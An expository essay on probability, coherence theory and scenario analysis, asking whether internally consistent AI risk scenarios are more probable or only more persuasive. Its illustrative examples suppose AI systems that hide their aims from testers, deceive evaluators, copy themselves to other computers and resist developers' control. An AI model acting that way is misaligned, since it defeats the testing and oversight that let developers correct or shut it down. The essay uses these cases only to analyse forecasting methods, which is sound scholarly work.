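# Does internal consistency make an AI risk scenario more probable, or only more persuasive?

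## What a scenario is, and what it means for one to be consistent

A scenario is a description of how the future could turn out. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to plan around things that nobody can predict well, such as energy prices, the climate or the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most scenarios cover several uncertain things. One about AI in 2030 might cover how capable the systems are, who owns them, and whether their developers can still control them. Scholars of the method ask for a "plausible, internally consistent" whole, according to the review *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025). Whether a good fit between the parts also makes a scenario more likely to come true depends on what one means by a good fit.

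Take two statements. The short one is that an AI developer loses control of one of its systems by 2035, meaning that it can no longer correct the system or switch it off. The long one is a story with five details that ends in the same event:

> Two AI companies in rival countries race to automate their own research. The company that is behind cuts its safety testing from months to days. Its next model learns to hide its aims from the testers. The company, unaware of this, puts the model in charge of its data centres. In 2033 the model copies itself to computers elsewhere, and the company can no longer correct it or switch it off.

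The short statement is more probable than the story, though many people would find the story more convincing because it supplies a motive and a mechanism that the short statement lacks. Every future in which the story comes true is also one in which a developer loses control by 2035. The short statement also covers many other futures, such as one with a single company and no race, one with a theft, or one where the same events happen in 2031. Psychologists call the error of judging the detailed version more probable the conjunction fallacy.

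### Factors, outcomes and their probabilities

*Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) defines a scenario as a combination of outcomes. A factor is an uncertain question, such as how fast AI will progress, and an outcome is one possible answer to it, such as "progress slows". A scenario contains one outcome for every factor, and its author often tells the combination as a story.

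The number of combinations grows very fast. Five factors with three outcomes each give 243 scenarios, and ten factors with five outcomes each give nearly ten million. Public policy and corporate studies typically describe four to eight scenarios.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a typical case. It scores six factors from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, and the report presents five narratives. In the most alarming, "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the systems have hidden goals that lead them to resist control.

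If a scenario is a full combination of outcomes, two different scenarios cannot both come true, and the complete list covers every possibility, as probability theory requires. The Government Office for Science uses the word more loosely and expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its narratives.

Three probabilities come up again and again. The marginal probability of an outcome is its probability whatever happens to the other factors. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. The joint probability is the probability that all the parts come true together. Let A be "AI companies cut their safety testing by 2030" and B be "a developer loses control of a system by 2035", and suppose, purely for illustration, that A has a probability of 0.40 and that B has a probability of 0.30 if A is true. Then:

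P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

0.12 = 0.40 × 0.30

Since P(B given A) can never be more than 1, the joint probability can never be more than P(A). This is the conjunction rule. It holds from the other side too. Suppose B has a probability of only 0.10 if the companies do not cut their testing. The marginal probability of B is then 0.12 + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.18, which is again above 0.12. In this example cutting the tests triples the risk of losing control, so A and B fit together well, and the pair is still less probable than either alone. (A good fit does make the pair more probable than it would be if A and B had nothing to do with each other.)

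Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, because it requires only that the cases in which both are true are a subset of the cases in which A is true. They add that it also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, including possibility theory and the theory of belief functions. So the rule still applies for someone who thinks the future of AI is too uncertain to put numbers on. They can decline to assign a probability to either the short statement or the five-detail story and still know that the story cannot be the more probable of the two.

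Each added detail multiplies in another probability. If each of the five details has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all five together have a chance of about 59%, not counting the ending. That figure applies only to this version of the story. The chance that a developer loses control by 2035 is the sum of the probabilities of every way it could happen, and may be higher or lower than 59%.

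### Three things that people call consistency

Writers on scenarios use "consistent" and "coherent" for at least three different properties, and often swap the two words.

The weakest form of consistency is freedom from contradiction. For example, a scenario contradicts itself if its AI systems in 2030 cannot finish any open-ended task without human help but also run a company's research with no human involved.

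Mutual support requires more than the absence of conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives an example of three beliefs that neither conflict with nor support one another: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that tomorrow is Wednesday. A scenario can be like this too. Suppose that in one scenario Chinese firms lead in humanoid robots, an American court denies copyright to AI-written novels, and Kenyan hospitals use AI to read X-rays. These events don't conflict, but none of them supports the others, so the set is neither coherent nor incoherent.

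The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces philosophers' attempts to define what coherence requires beyond consistency. A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, which hardly any real set of beliefs achieves. C. I. Lewis required only that each belief become more probable if the others are true. "Take-Off" looks coherent by Lewis's standard. An arms race makes it more probable that developers neglect safety, and neglect makes it more probable that they miss a system's hidden goals. Somebody who learned in 2030 that developers had neglected safety would also have more reason to think that there had been a race.

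The parts of a scenario can make each other less probable without contradicting each other. For example, AI systems might outperform experts at nearly everything by 2030 while businesses still use them only for a few narrow tasks. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability drives higher adoption, and on that assumption each half of this scenario makes the other less probable. But the Office also accepts that the combination is possible, for instance if access is heavily constrained or legal and cultural barriers persist. A scenario builder who kept only combinations whose parts support one another would drop this one.

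The builder could also repair the scenario by adding a third part, "governments ration access to the best systems", which explains how high capability and low adoption could occur together. This makes the scenario more coherent, but by the conjunction rule it also makes it less probable, or at best equally probable, because the version without the explanation already included the futures in which governments ration access.

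Probabilistic coherence is different because it is a property of a person's judgements rather than of the story. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 75% to "developers keep control of all their systems until 2035" and 30% to "a developer loses control by 2035". Exactly one of these claims must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 105%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the same two numbers to show why this is a fault. Somebody who acts on them will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the first claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the second is. They will spend $105 and get back $100 whichever claim is true.

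Anyone who ranks the five-detail story above the short statement can be made to lose money in the same way. Suppose the analyst gives the story 10% and the short statement 5%, and so gives "no developer loses control" 95%. The analyst will pay $10 for a bet on the story and $95 for a bet that no developer loses control. At most one of those bets can pay out its $100, so the analyst loses at least $5.

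Any of these properties can be present without the others. A person can be coherent about a self-contradictory scenario by giving it a probability of zero, or give a well-constructed story probabilities that break the rules of probability. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, in his account of coherent belief, listed logical consistency, probabilistic consistency, and the number and strength of the connections between beliefs as separate criteria. The Stanford entry on coherentism notes that he had little to say about how to weigh them when they conflict.

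### What a contradiction settles

A scenario's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible futures in which it is true. A self-contradictory scenario is true in none of them, so its probability is zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

The absence of a contradiction shows only that a scenario comes true in at least one possible future, which might have a probability of one half or one in a billion. Philosophers even dispute whether the probability has to be above zero. Some defend a norm called Regularity, under which every logically consistent claim deserves a probability greater than zero. The usual counterexample is a coin of unknown bias. Someone who considers every bias between "always tails" and "always heads" equally likely will give a probability of zero to the coin being exactly fair, because a single point on a line has no length, and this is not obviously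 incoherent.

Scenario builders usually rule out more than logical contradictions, however. Salo and colleagues describe a common scale on which experts rate pairs of outcomes from −3 to 3, where −3 means "strongly inconsistent", or very unlikely to occur together. A builder who deletes every such pair assigns zero probability to combinations that may have a one-in-fifty chance of occurring. If there are many such pairs, the deleted futures can have a substantial combined probability.

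Mutual support cannot pick out the true scenario either. Critics of coherentism raise the alternative systems objection, that for any coherent set of beliefs there may be others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. The Government Office for Science describes all five British narratives as internally coherent. But in "Slow Burn" AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030, in "Augmented Growth" it matches most humans at most of them, and in "Take-Off" it outperforms experts at virtually all. At most one of these can be right about 2030. If coherence were enough to make a scenario more likely than not, the probabilities of these three would add up to more than 150%.

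### Exploring and forecasting

How much this matters depends on what the scenario is for. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. They count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, but note that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected that usage.

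Most published AI scenarios try to show what can happen. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and assign no probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work.

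Selecting scenarios by consistency makes sense for this purpose. A minister who wants to know whether a policy would work across a range of futures needs a handful of distinct scenarios, each clear enough to reason about. A muddled combination is less informative, so little is lost by leaving it out. It also doesn't matter much if each scenario is improbable. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats low probability as normal for the method.

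A forecaster, by contrast, has to spread 100% over everything that could happen, including the awkward combinations that the selection throws away. In the Government Office for Science's original 2023 set, five factors with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team removed 19 as implausible or incoherent, and experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they judged most diverse and informative. If the 13 were equally likely and the other 19 impossible, the chosen five would hold 5/13 of the probability, or about 38%. The true share could be higher or lower, but nobody in that process was trying to make it high.

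The updated 2026 narratives contain a neater example. One of the Office's key findings is that it expects the frontier AI market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. Yet in "Open Frontier", one of its five narratives, many companies and nations are competing at the frontier by that year. This is not a mistake, because the narrative is meant for testing policies. But it passed every coherence test the Office applied, even though it conflicts with what the Office expects.

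Not everyone keeps the two uses apart. Bunn and Salo, in *Forecasting with scenarios* (1993), argued that scenario development was converging with forecasting practice. They also proposed three criteria of scenario quality that Salo and colleagues still use. A set of scenarios should be comprehensive, representing the full range of futures that matter to the decision. Each scenario should be consistent, meaning that its combination of outcomes is plausible given what people know. And the work should be coherent, meaning that it rests on a sound theory of reasoning about uncertainty. Coherence in this sense is close to probabilistic coherence and very different from what the Government Office for Science means by "internally coherent".

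The criteria can conflict. Adding scenarios makes a set more comprehensive, but eventually the added ones are less plausible. Salo and colleagues, whose example is the safety of nuclear waste repositories, worry most about building too few scenarios, because analysts may then underestimate or ignore the risk in those they did not build. That may be tolerable when the aim is for an organisation to learn something, but it is much less so when the question is whether a repository is safe. The same arguably applies to whether a developer could lose control of an AI system. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can compensate by deliberately including dangerous scenarios and allowing for the ones left out, but they object that analysts who use no probabilities cannot check whether the allowance was large enough.

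## When parts that fit together make the whole more probable

In the earlier example, AI companies cut their safety testing with a probability of 40%, and a developer lost control of a system with a probability of 18%. If the two events had nothing to do with each other, both would happen with a probability of 0.40 × 0.18, or 7.2%. Their joint probability was 12%, which is 1.67 times as high. This multiple is the pair's coherence ratio:

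coherence ratio = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

Rearranging it gives an identity:

joint probability = coherence ratio × product of the marginal probabilities

The identity holds for any number of parts, as long as each has some chance of happening. The ratio is 1 when the parts are independent and 0 when they contradict each other. A scenario's probability therefore depends both on how well its parts fit together and on how probable each part is on its own.

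### The same ratio in philosophy and in scenario analysis

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed this ratio in 1999 as a measure of how coherent a set of beliefs is. According to Olsson's *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001), Shogenji thought two beliefs are more coherent the more the truth of one raises the probability of the other. Rudolf Carnap had already discussed the same formula in 1950 as a measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

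Salo and colleagues use Shogenji's measure for pairs of outcomes, to measure how strongly one promotes or hinders the other. They ask an expert how many times more likely outcome A becomes once the expert knows that outcome B occurs, which is P(A given B) ÷ P(A). Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, call this ratio the cross-impact multiplier. They prefer this question partly because people seem to judge relative sizes better than absolute ones. Their method then uses the answers to calculate a probability for every possible scenario.

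The ratio is the same in both directions. In the example, learning that a developer has cut testing raises the probability of a loss of control by a factor of 1.67, and learning only of a loss of control raises the probability of cuts in testing by the same factor. So a high ratio does not show which part causes which, or that either causes the other. Roponen and Salo give the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. Neither sets off the other, but they tend to ring together because a fire sets off both. The parts of an AI scenario can also share a cause in this way, even when the story presents them as a chain of causes.

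For three parts, the formula in Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* shows that the ratio is the factor by which A raises the probability of B, multiplied by the factor by which A and B together raise the probability of C.

### What a better fit can and cannot do

Three results follow from the identity.

**If the probability of each part stays fixed, a better fit between the parts makes the whole more probable, up to a ceiling.** Suppose one outcome has a probability of 30% and another 20%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 6%. If they occur together twice as often as independence implies (a ratio of 2), it is 12%. But the pair cannot occur more often than its rarer member, so its probability cannot exceed 20%, and the ratio cannot exceed 3.33.

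Salo and colleagues state that the coherence ratio of any pair can be at most 1 divided by the larger of the two marginal probabilities. Two outcomes that each have a probability of 90% can have a ratio of at most 1.11, however naturally they go together. A ratio of 10 is possible only if neither outcome has a probability above 10%. A very high ratio is therefore a sign that the parts are rare.

Salo and colleagues also show that the multipliers in any row of a cross-impact matrix must average exactly 1 when each is weighted by the probability of its outcome. Some combinations can therefore fit better than chance only if others fit worse. An expert who thinks an arms race fits better than chance with every possible pace of AI progress has made a mistake.

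**An added detail never makes the whole more probable, even when it improves the fit.** Adding a detail D multiplies the joint probability by P(D given the rest), which is at most 1. It multiplies the coherence ratio by P(D given the rest) ÷ P(D), which is above 1 whenever the rest of the story makes D more likely. So a detail that the story leads us to expect raises the ratio but lowers the probability, or at best leaves it unchanged.

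**A tightly linked scenario made of rare parts can be less probable than a loose one made of common parts.** A scenario's probability is the product of its parts' individual probabilities, multiplied by the ratio that measures how strongly the parts are linked. That product can differ between two scenarios by far more than the ratio does.

### Eight scenarios with invented numbers

A small model illustrates all three results. It has three factors with two outcomes each. Progress in AI is Fast or Gradual, governments Race or Agree, and by some date developers have either Lost control of a system or Held on to it. The numbers are invented.

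Before counting any links, the odds are 1 to 4 for Fast against Gradual, 5 to 1 for Race against Agree, and 1 to 9 for Lost against Held. Multiplying the numbers for a scenario's three parts gives its base weight, which is 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 for Fast–Race–Lost.

Fast, Race and Lost match one another, as do Gradual, Agree and Held. Each matching pair doubles a scenario's weight. Fast–Race–Lost has three matching pairs, so its weight rises from 5 to 40. Gradual–Race–Held has only one (Gradual with Held), so its weight rises from 180 to 360. The weights add up to 846, and dividing each weight by 846 gives that scenario's probability.

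| Scenario | Base weight | Matching pairs | Final weight | Probability | Coherence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual–Race–Held | 180 | 1 | 360 | 42.6% | 0.92 |
| Gradual–Agree–Held | 36 | 3 | 288 | 34.0% | 1.24 |
| Fast–Race–Held | 45 | 1 | 90 | 10.6% | 1.07 |
| Fast–Race–Lost | 5 | 3 | 40 | 4.7% | 4.0 |
| Gradual–Race–Lost | 20 | 1 | 40 | 4.7% | 0.86 |
| Fast–Agree–Held | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2.1% | 0.36 |
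| Gradual–Agree–Lost | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.9% | 0.29 |
| Fast–Agree–Lost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.34 |

Adding up the rows gives marginal probabilities of 17.7% for Fast, 62.6% for Race and 10.6% for Lost. If these were independent, Fast–Race–Lost would have a probability of about 1.2%. Because the parts fit together well, its probability is 4.7%, four times as high. This coherence ratio of 4.0 is by far the highest of the eight.

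It is still only one-ninth as probable as Gradual–Race–Held, whose parts are slightly less likely to occur together than if they were independent. The marginal probabilities of Gradual, Race and Held multiply to 46%, and the ratio of 0.92 lowers that only to about 42%. A consistency test based only on the links between parts would keep the two scenarios with three matching pairs and reject Gradual–Race–Held, the most probable scenario of all.

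The result does not depend much on the choice of doubling. Fast–Race–Lost would become as probable as Gradual–Race–Held only if each matching pair multiplied the weight by 6 instead of 2. It could never become as probable as Gradual–Agree–Held, which has the same number of matching pairs but whose parts are more common. Gradual–Agree–Held stays 7.2 times as probable however strong the links are.

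Gradual–Race–Lost has exactly the same probability as Fast–Race–Lost, but a ratio of only 0.86. In this model, the total probability of losing control is 10.6%, and the most coherent route accounts for 44% of that. A team that published only that route would leave out more than half of the probability of losing control.

Suppose we add a fourth detail to Fast–Race–Lost, that an AI system had deceived its testers, and that this is 60% likely given the other three. The longer scenario has a probability of 4.7% × 0.6, or 2.8%. If such deception has a marginal probability of 10%, the coherence ratio rises sixfold, from 4 to 24.

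### When agreement is evidence

In the model the probabilities are given, but real readers rarely know them. Instead, they have a story whose parts fit together. Philosophers have long asked whether that fit is a reason to believe the story, and they usually start with the example of witnesses.

In a 1946 book, C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Even if each report alone is weak evidence and the story is improbable to begin with, agreement among several witnesses makes the story very probable. There are so many possible false stories that witnesses who independently told false ones would hardly ever tell the same one.

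For example, suppose one of 100 people committed a theft. Each witness independently names the thief 20% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names someone, the probability that this person is guilty is 20%. Two witnesses will both be right 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and will name the same wrong person only 0.65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 99). So if they agree, the probability that they are right is 4 ÷ 4.65, or 86%. If three agree, it is over 99%.

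Agreement raises the probability only if the witnesses have not copied each other and each is better than a guesser. If the second witness repeats the name the first one gave, they will always agree, so the probability stays at 20%. If both pick a name at random and happen to pick the same one, the probability that they are right is 1%, as it was before either spoke.

BonJour argued in 1985 that witnesses need no initial credibility, because enough agreement among really independent witnesses will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that this is wrong for witnesses who all report the same thing, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended the proof to witnesses who report different things. If a witness is as likely to make a report when it is false as when it is true, the report doesn't change the probability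 of its content. Olsson proved that two such reports from independent witnesses don't change the probability of their contents either, however well those contents fit.

Olsson calls two reports independent if each depends directly only on the fact it is about. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Once we hear Peter's report, we should think it a little more likely that Helen will mention a gun, because professional criminals are more likely to own one. The reports are still independent, because they are connected only through the facts. They would not be independent if Helen mentioned the gun because she had heard Peter.

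Even when both conditions hold, the probability of the story depends on how reliable the witnesses are as well as how much they agree. If the witnesses in the theft example were right only 5% of the time, two who named the same person would be right with a probability of 22%, compared with 86% for the better witnesses. Olsson criticises Lewis for overlooking this when applying the argument to memory. Lewis held that nobody can say how credible a single memory is at the outset, and that this does not matter because coherence will make up for it. But nobody can tell how much coherence is enough without knowing how credible the memories were to start with.

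### The detective and the twin

The modern debate started with a short paper by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield in 1994, which Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, quotes at length. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, since he had a motive and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. Another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective's beliefs now fit together badly. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him, and everything falls into place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

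1. Adding the belief about the twin makes the detective's set of beliefs more coherent.
2. The belief about the twin does not follow from the others, so the larger set is less likely to contain only true beliefs.
3. So a more coherent set can be less likely to be true as a whole than a less coherent one.
4. If coherence were "truth-conducive", more coherence would always mean a higher probability of truth. So coherence is not truth-conducive.

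Nobody in the debate denies the third step, which is the conjunction rule. Adding "governments ration access to the best systems" to repair a scenario with high capability and low adoption cannot make the scenario more probable, just as adding the twin could not. The disagreement is about whether the fourth step uses the right test.

Merricks thinks it does not. On his view, what matters is whether each belief is more likely to be true, because people want true beliefs more than they want a set of beliefs with no errors. Someone who wanted only to avoid errors would do best to believe almost nothing. And the belief that Dunnit did it is more probable with the twin than without him.

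Other critics object that Klein and Warfield left out the detective's evidence. Charles Cross made a version of this point in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), and Olsson builds his own definition on it. They ask how probable a set of claims is given that somebody believes or reports them. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that, by this measure, a longer, more coherent set can be more probable than the shorter one.

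The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler case to explain the dispute. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Tweety comes from a zoo where 1% of the animals are penguins, 0.1% are other flightless birds, 48.9% are birds that fly and 50% are flightless animals of other kinds. Each informant is four times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl report, the probability that both are right is about 4%. After Rick reports, the probability that all three are right is about 14%. The longer story is more probable because Rick's report is new evidence that supports what Jane and Carl said.

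These replies seem right about detectives, but they don't help a scenario builder. The detective found evidence of a twin, and Rick presumably saw Tweety. A scenario builder who adds a detail to make the story hang together usually has no new evidence for it. Without a new report, the builder has only added a claim, and Klein and Warfield's arithmetic holds for added claims exactly as they gave it.

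Merricks's test gives a similar answer. In the eight-scenario model, the probability of losing control is 10.6%, or 30.8% if progress is fast and governments race. A reader of Fast–Race–Lost may well estimate a probability near the higher figure. But the author has only described a fast race, and without evidence that one is coming, the probability of losing control is still 10.6%.

### Shogenji's reply and the objection to it

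Shogenji answered Klein and Warfield differently. He agreed that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be entirely true. Someone who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others and that some animals sometimes sleep holds two nearly unrelated beliefs and is almost certainly right about both. Medical science as a whole is highly coherent and almost certainly contains errors. But he thought this comparison was unfair, because the beliefs about rocks and animals are individually much more likely to be true than those in medical science. A fair test compares sets with the same "total individual strength", his name for the product of the marginals. Among such sets, the more coherent one is always more probable. This is the first of the three results above, and it follows from the identity in one line.

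Olsson replied to this in 2001 with two objections. The first is that Shogenji's result concerns the probability of the claims alone, not their probability given that somebody believes them. The second is that Shogenji's measure has the total individual strength as its denominator, so one cannot hold strength fixed and still let coherence vary freely. Olsson compares this with a medical trial. A trial of a blood-pressure drug should keep the patients' diet the same, but a trial of a whole way of life should not, because diet is part of what it tests.

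We don't need to decide who is right about the word "truth-conducive" to assess scenarios, since the two agree on the arithmetic. Shogenji's condition usually doesn't hold when somebody compares two scenarios. The product of the marginals, for instance, is 1.2% for Fast–Race–Lost and 46% for Gradual–Race–Held. His result does apply when an analyst revises one scenario without changing the marginals, for example after learning that arms races and losses of control are more closely connected than the analyst had thought.

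### An impossibility result

Klein and Warfield's critics had moved the question to claims that independent and partly reliable sources report. One might hope that under those conditions more coherence would at least mean more probability, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, showed that four plausible premises about this contradict each other:

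- Separability: the more coherent the reports are, the more confident one may be that they are all true, other things being equal.
- Holism: coherence applies to sets of any size, and not just to how well a single claim fits one's background beliefs.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons form a consistent ranking.
- Probabilism: how coherent a set is depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it and their combinations.

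Their proof compares two sets of three claims. Before any reports, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how the other 95% is divided. The last two columns show the probability that all three claims are true once three independent sources have reported them. A "good" source is ten times as likely to report its claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and a "poor" source is twice as likely.

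| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | After good sources | After poor sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set 2 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the chance that exactly one claim is false matters most, and it is lower in Set 2. Poor sources could well make two mistakes, and Set 2 has a 70% chance of containing exactly two false claims.

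Ordering requires one of the sets to be at least as coherent as the other, and Probabilism requires that the quality of the sources not affect which one. If Set 1 is at least as coherent, Separability fails with good sources, and if Set 2 is, Separability fails with poor ones. Every measure of coherence that depends only on probabilities, including Shogenji's, therefore violates Separability. The problem does not arise for sets of two claims that are equally probable beforehand, but scenarios nearly always have at least three factors.

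Bovens and Hartmann doubt Ordering because there may sometimes be no answer to which of two sets is more coherent, even for somebody who knows all the probabilities. They had already proposed a partial ranking in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), in which one set is no less coherent than another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability. If they are right, a team that sorts its scenarios from most to least coherent may be imposing an order that doesn't exist.

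Olsson published a different proof in 2005, using just two witnesses who say the same thing and letting the initial probability of their claim vary. He concluded that no measure of coherence can be truth-conducive unless it gives such witnesses the same score whatever the probabilities are.

### Replies since

According to Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, last revised in September 2025, some philosophers accept the impossibility results and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. One is Staffan Angere, whose *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) treats measures of coherence as rules of thumb for people who know only some of the relevant probabilities. His computer simulations suggest that, by almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, explains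 the apparent link differently. In his model, a higher degree of coherence indicates that the separate pieces of evidence are individually stronger, and this individual support makes the hypothesis more probable, with coherence playing no independent part.

The other camp doubts the premises. Huemer, who helped start the argument against BonJour, now considers his 1997 refutation mistaken and prefers a different definition of independence. The Stanford entry treats this as a serious drawback, because the standard definition has proved so useful elsewhere. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems matter less to the theory of knowledge than most people suppose. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that gives up two principles that earlier work treated as obvious. Researchers still disagree on how to measure coherence.

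Lydia McGrew's suggestion is arguably the most useful one for scenarios. In 2016 she proposed that philosophers ask whether the *evidence* fits together in support of some hypothesis, instead of whether the contents of the reports fit each other. The hypothesis can be much broader than the reports taken together. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise ask what evidence supports the headline claim, leaving aside how well the episodes of the story connect.

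### A scenario's parts as witnesses

So agreement counts as evidence if the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable. One can treat each part of a scenario, such as "progress will be fast" or "governments will race", as a report and ask whether these reports meet the two conditions.

A scenario written by a single team does badly on independence. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports adds little support if the sources have talked to each other, or if one saw the jacket and the others merely inferred the knife and the affair from it.

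Scenario teams discuss the parts together and choose later parts to fit earlier ones, as they are supposed to. Having decided that progress is fast, they ask what governments would do in that case and write down the answer. The parts would therefore fit whether or not the scenario was going to come true, just as two witnesses always give the same name when the second copies the first. Lewis wrote that coherence is no evidence of fact in a set "fabricated out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel".

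Filtering has the same effect. The Government Office for Science removed the combinations it judged incoherent, so the coherence of the remaining ones was not evidence for any of them.

It is less clear whether a team is reliable. A team can know a good deal about some of its factors, and someone who follows chip production may well predict the pace of progress better than a guesser would. For other factors, such as how two rival governments would behave in a new kind of crisis, it is hard to see what record could show that anyone predicts better than a guesser. Where a team does have such knowledge, it makes that part of the scenario more probable whether or not the other parts fit it.

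Separate teams would be better, but they are not quite like witnesses either. Bovens and Hartmann's independent sources learn about the facts by observing them, and nobody has observed 2030. Forecasters rely largely on the same present evidence, such as test results for new models, company announcements and one another's scenarios. If ten teams all foresee an arms race, this may show mainly that today's evidence suggests a race to people who think alike. Their agreement still counts for something, since Olsson notes that a small amount of dependence weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it. But it is weaker evidence than the agreement of ten independent witnesses, and it is difficult to say how much weaker.

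A project could ask different experts about different factors, without showing any of them the others' answers, and then check whether the answers fit together. If they did, their coherence would be evidence of the kind Lewis had in mind, though probably weak.

The links between the parts can still make a scenario more probable, but they do so through the coherence ratio. In the eight-scenario model, they raise the probability of Fast–Race–Lost from 1.2%, which it would have if its parts were independent, to 4.7%. A reader who starts from 4.7% and then raises it because the story is coherent has counted the same links twice.

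## Morphological analysis: consistency as a filter on combinations

Teams that start with thousands of combinations need some way of getting down to a handful. Many use general morphological analysis, which deletes combinations whose parts cannot go together. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, list later uses that range from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing. It works like this:

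1. List the factors, and give each a few possible outcomes.
2. Form the grid of every possible combination.
3. Take the outcomes of different factors two at a time, and judge whether the two could exist together.
4. Delete every combination that contains an impossible pair.

The third step makes the method practical, because there are far fewer pairs than combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calculates that nine factors with four outcomes each form 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. Ruling out one pair as impossible removes 16,384 combinations. Typically 1–10% of the combinations survive. Ritchey notes that many more often survive in scenarios about the distant future, because it is hard to rule anything out with confidence.

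### Reasons for deleting a pair

Ritchey separates logical, empirical and normative reasons, and they bear on probability very differently.

A logical contradiction follows from what the words mean. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, one factor included the outcome "only the largest cities get shelters" and another included "everyone gets the same quality of shelter". They cannot both be true, so deleting the pair rules out no possible scenario.

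An empirical incompatibility is based on what people know about the world. For example, engineers cannot yet prevent earthquakes, so a disaster plan cannot pair earthquakes with prevention. But Ritchey's definition also covers "highly improbable" pairs, so deleting empirically incompatible pairs can discard futures that might happen.

Normative reasons concern what ought to happen. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, even though they agreed this was entirely possible and similar mismatches had caused problems in the past. Ruling it out makes sense when designing a good rescue service. It would be a mistake in a scenario about AI, since "companies release systems they have not tested" may be bad practice and also quite likely.

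Zwicky marked each pair as either possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but "unlikely or far-fetched", which lets a team keep them. He also tells teams to write down their reason for each judgement as they go. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether a scenario was left out because it was impossible, improbable or unwelcome.

### A small grid about AI

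The following grid has five factors:

| Factor | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Progress in AI by 2035 | slow; steady; fast |
| Governments | a treaty that prevents fast progress; ordinary competition; an all-out race |
| Developer of the best system | an American company; a Chinese company; an international project |
| Its lead over the closest rival | under a year; over a year |
| Gap between the best American and the best Chinese company, whichever is ahead | under a year; over a year |

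These outcomes form 108 combinations and 67 pairs. Suppose the team deletes three of the pairs. Fast progress contradicts a treaty that prevents it, which removes 12 combinations. The team also thinks that governments would not race for a technology that was improving slowly, which removes another 12. Finally, it thinks that racing governments would not let an international project have the best system. This rules out 12 combinations, but four of them are already gone, so it removes eight more and leaves 76.

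Fourteen of these are still impossible. Take an American company that leads every rival by over a year, while the gap between the best American and the best Chinese company is under a year. This is a contradiction, because the Chinese company is one of the rivals. Yet every pair passes:

- A long lead and a narrow gap can go together if an international project is ahead of both companies.
- An American leader can have a long lead if the gap is wide.
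- An American leader can have a narrow gap if its lead is short.

The same applies to a Chinese leader. Only a check on all three outcomes together brings the count down to 62.

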